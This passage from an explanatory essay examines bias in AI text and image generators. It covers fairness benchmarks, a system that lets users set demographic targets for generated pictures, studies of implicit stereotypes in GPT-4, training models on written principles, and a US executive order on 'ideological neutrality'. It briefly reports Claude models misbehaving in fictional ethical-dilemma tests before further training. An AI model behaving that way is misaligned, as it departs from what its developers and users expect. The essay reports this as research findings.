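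Training can also improve difference awareness. *DART* (2026) raised a small model's accuracy on the benchmark from 39.0% to 68.8% by training it on a stronger model's explanations. As accuracy improved, some of the model's own explanations became more harmful, and the researchers had to train it again to repair them.

These results apply only partly to stories and pictures. The questions are multiple-choice and largely reflect American norms, and the "correct" answers about values are open to dispute. For example, a person who opposes affirmative action would reject many of the answers scored as correct in the table.

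Free-form answers can also contain problems that multiple-choice tests miss. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of requests that differed only in a person's race or gender. They labeled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer, should not, or could reasonably do either. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to be more helpful, using only pairs where the answer should stay the same. Its answers became more helpful, but the differences between groups grew.

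Matching the rewards for the two answers in each pair slowed this growth but did not prevent it. Another method, which matched the model's word probabilities for the two requests, did well on multiple-choice tests but much less well on free-form answers, where the model inserted needless remarks about the person's group. Demir and colleagues decided not to release their scoring rubrics because they did not want to present as the truth their judgments about when group membership matters.

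### Letting the user set the target

Nizam and Davis's 2026 system makes the target an explicit part of the request. If the user chooses published statistics as the target, GPT-4o supplies the percentages for the occupation, with sources and a confidence estimate. The software then writes one prompt for each group and divides the N pictures among the prompts, so a group with target share q gets about q·N of them.

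The method does the arithmetic outside the image model, which only has to draw the person described. It therefore avoids the failure that Jiang and colleagues saw when they stated a target in the prompt.

Nizam and Davis tested the system on 30 occupations and six other descriptions, using DALL·E 2 and three versions of Stable Diffusion. Software measured skin tone on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, from lightest (I) to darkest (VI). With one Stable Diffusion model, 69% of the people shown in high-status occupations originally had type II skin and under 2% had types V or VI. When the target was equal shares, 27% had type II and 30% had types V or VI. In low-status occupations, the share with type VI skin fell from 34% to 18%.

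Two earlier methods made the skew worse. One, EntiGen, produced dark skin in 77% of pictures for moderate-status occupations and 93% for low-status ones, against a target of a third. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions seldom mention light skin because writers take it for granted, so prompting for light skin has little effect while prompting for dark skin has a strong one. This fits Seshadri and colleagues' finding that caption writers mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Words for different groups may therefore not work equally well in a rewritten prompt.

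The skin tones clearly moved toward the target, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Nizam and Davis score the distance from the target as the sum of squared differences between actual and desired shares. For high-status occupations, they report that the score fell from 0.179 to 0.023, but the skin tones they report for the original pictures imply a starting score of at least 0.22.

The system has other weaknesses:

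- It sets most occupational targets by race but measures skin tone, so the experiment cannot show whether the pictures matched a racial target.
- GPT-4o may supply wrong statistics.
- The researchers did not check whether a group word also changed the person's clothes, expression or surroundings, as happened to the successful man's house in Park and colleagues' tests.
- Dividing pictures by quota works for a batch of 50, but most people want one or a few. A service would have to draw the group at random or keep a record across users.

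Letting users choose avoids the central mistake in Gemini, because a teacher who wants a historically accurate picture can say so and the system does not have to guess. This helps only users who notice that they have a choice.

### Can a model learn the principle?

A text corpus contains arguments for equality as well as stereotypes. A model might therefore learn that a person's gender should not determine their job, even though word frequencies in the corpus link jobs to gender. If so, a short written principle might replace thousands of separate targets.

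Models do learn the idea of fairness. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests. When questions lacked the information needed to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly answered that there wasn't enough information in 98% of cases, instead of relying on a stereotype.

They then used a test adapted from psychology. It gives a model two names or group labels and a list of words, and asks it to write one of the two beside each word. For "Julia" and "Ben" with words about weddings and offices, the score is

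(share of Julia's words that are about weddings) + (share of Ben's words that are about offices) − 1.

A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a complete stereotype. In a typical answer about school subjects, GPT-4 gave "girl" five arts and humanities subjects out of seven and "boy" five science and mathematics subjects out of seven, for a score of 0.43. When it sorted eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words, it gave all the pleasant ones to "white" and all the unpleasant ones to "black".

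Bai and colleagues, who published a version of their study in PNAS in 2025, tested eight models for 21 stereotypes and found 19 of them. Larger models tended to show stronger stereotyped associations. The researchers also asked the models to make decisions, such as which of two invented candidates should apply for which job. GPT-4 tended to suggest executive jobs for White candidates and secretarial jobs for Black ones. The bias in decisions was weaker than the bias in word associations.

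The word test is limited because it forces a choice between two groups without relevant information, so the model has little to go on except associations from its corpus. A person who knows a stereotype but rejects it might also recognize which answer the list suggests. The decision test partly addresses this objection, because the associations there affected advice about people.

A model therefore seems to contain both the principle and the stereotype, and the form of the request affects which one shapes the answer. A question about fairness resembles passages in which people argue about fairness, while a list of names and words does not. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT produced biased associations, then pointed out the bias when asked a follow-up question. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that letting models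 reason before they answer reduces such bias in some cases. An open-ended prompt for a story about an engineer is probably closer to the word list, since it does not raise the question of fairness.

Developers can also train a model on principles directly. Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models, which states how they should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. When the model itself faced fictional dilemmas in a test, its misbehavior fell almost to zero. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, which suggests that training on reasons carries over to new situations better than training on examples.

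But in a December 2026 update on his team's priorities, Jack Lindsey, who works on interpreting models' internal signals at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only narrow contexts.

Anthropic's experiments were about misbehavior and character, and Bai and colleagues measured associations and choices between two people. None of this work tested whether a principle brings each group's share of a model's outputs to a target.

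A principle alone may not make a model's answers match a target distribution of groups. "Do not stereotype" applies to one answer at a time, and a model could follow it by making every engineer a woman. Zheng and colleagues found something close to this in stories about chief executives, although nobody outside the companies knows whether written principles caused it. Even if a principle named a percentage, the model would still have to vary its answers at the right rate across separate conversations. Principles seem more useful for deciding whether a prompt leaves the choice of group open, which Gemini failed to do. Software could then draw the group from the target distribution.

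### Who writes the words

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The new version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It drops much of the earlier detailed guidance on style. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgment for cases that instructions do not cover, and it is exploring ways to teach them the reasons behind the principles.

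The Gemini episode supports this approach. A model that took into account Google's reason for wanting a range of football players could have determined that the reason did not apply to Vikings. Publishing the values also lets outsiders criticize them.

But a value such as "care" is harder to audit than a rule. An outsider can count how many generated engineers are women and compare the result with a stated target, while "care" has no such target. Faithfulness to the user's intent also helps least with open prompts. It is enough to decide the teacher's race when a user asks for a Black teacher, but someone who types "an engineer" has expressed no intention about gender, so the model's learned tendencies or the company's unstated preferences determine which gender appears.

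Governments have also begun to write such principles. In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers in pictures, and requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Truth-seeking means a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means it should not favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

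The order directly concerns group shares, because its description of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". In follow-up guidance from December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put the principles into their contracts and to collect documents from vendors, such as descriptions of the model and its acceptable uses.

Supporters of the order can point to a real fault in diversity instructions, which Wan and colleagues found reduce accuracy. A government that uses AI to inform the public has good reason to insist on accurate history. The order also governs only what agencies buy, not what companies sell to others, and any large customer sets requirements for its suppliers.

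The main objection is that the order treats a model's existing shares as neutral, when they already reflect developers' decisions about filters, captions and sampling. When OpenAI's filters removed a disproportionate number of women from DALL·E 2's training data, the company reweighted the remaining pictures to compensate. Both steps changed how often women appeared, and the order does not make clear whether the reweighting would count as manipulation. Critics can also object that the order is not itself neutral, because its example of dogma is one side's ideas. The order's vague terms may also lead a company that wants federal contracts to abandon fairness work that has no effect on accuracy.

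Truth-seeking can also conflict with treating all groups the same, because accurate answers sometimes have to distinguish between groups. Wang and colleagues' questions about employment law have answers that depend on religion or sex, and their debiasing prompts led models away from correct answers about the workforce.

The order does allow developers to build in ideological judgments that the user asks for or can readily see. A system like Nizam and Davis's might qualify, because the user selects the target and can inspect it. The agency would still have to choose a default for employees who type "an engineer" and don't select a target.
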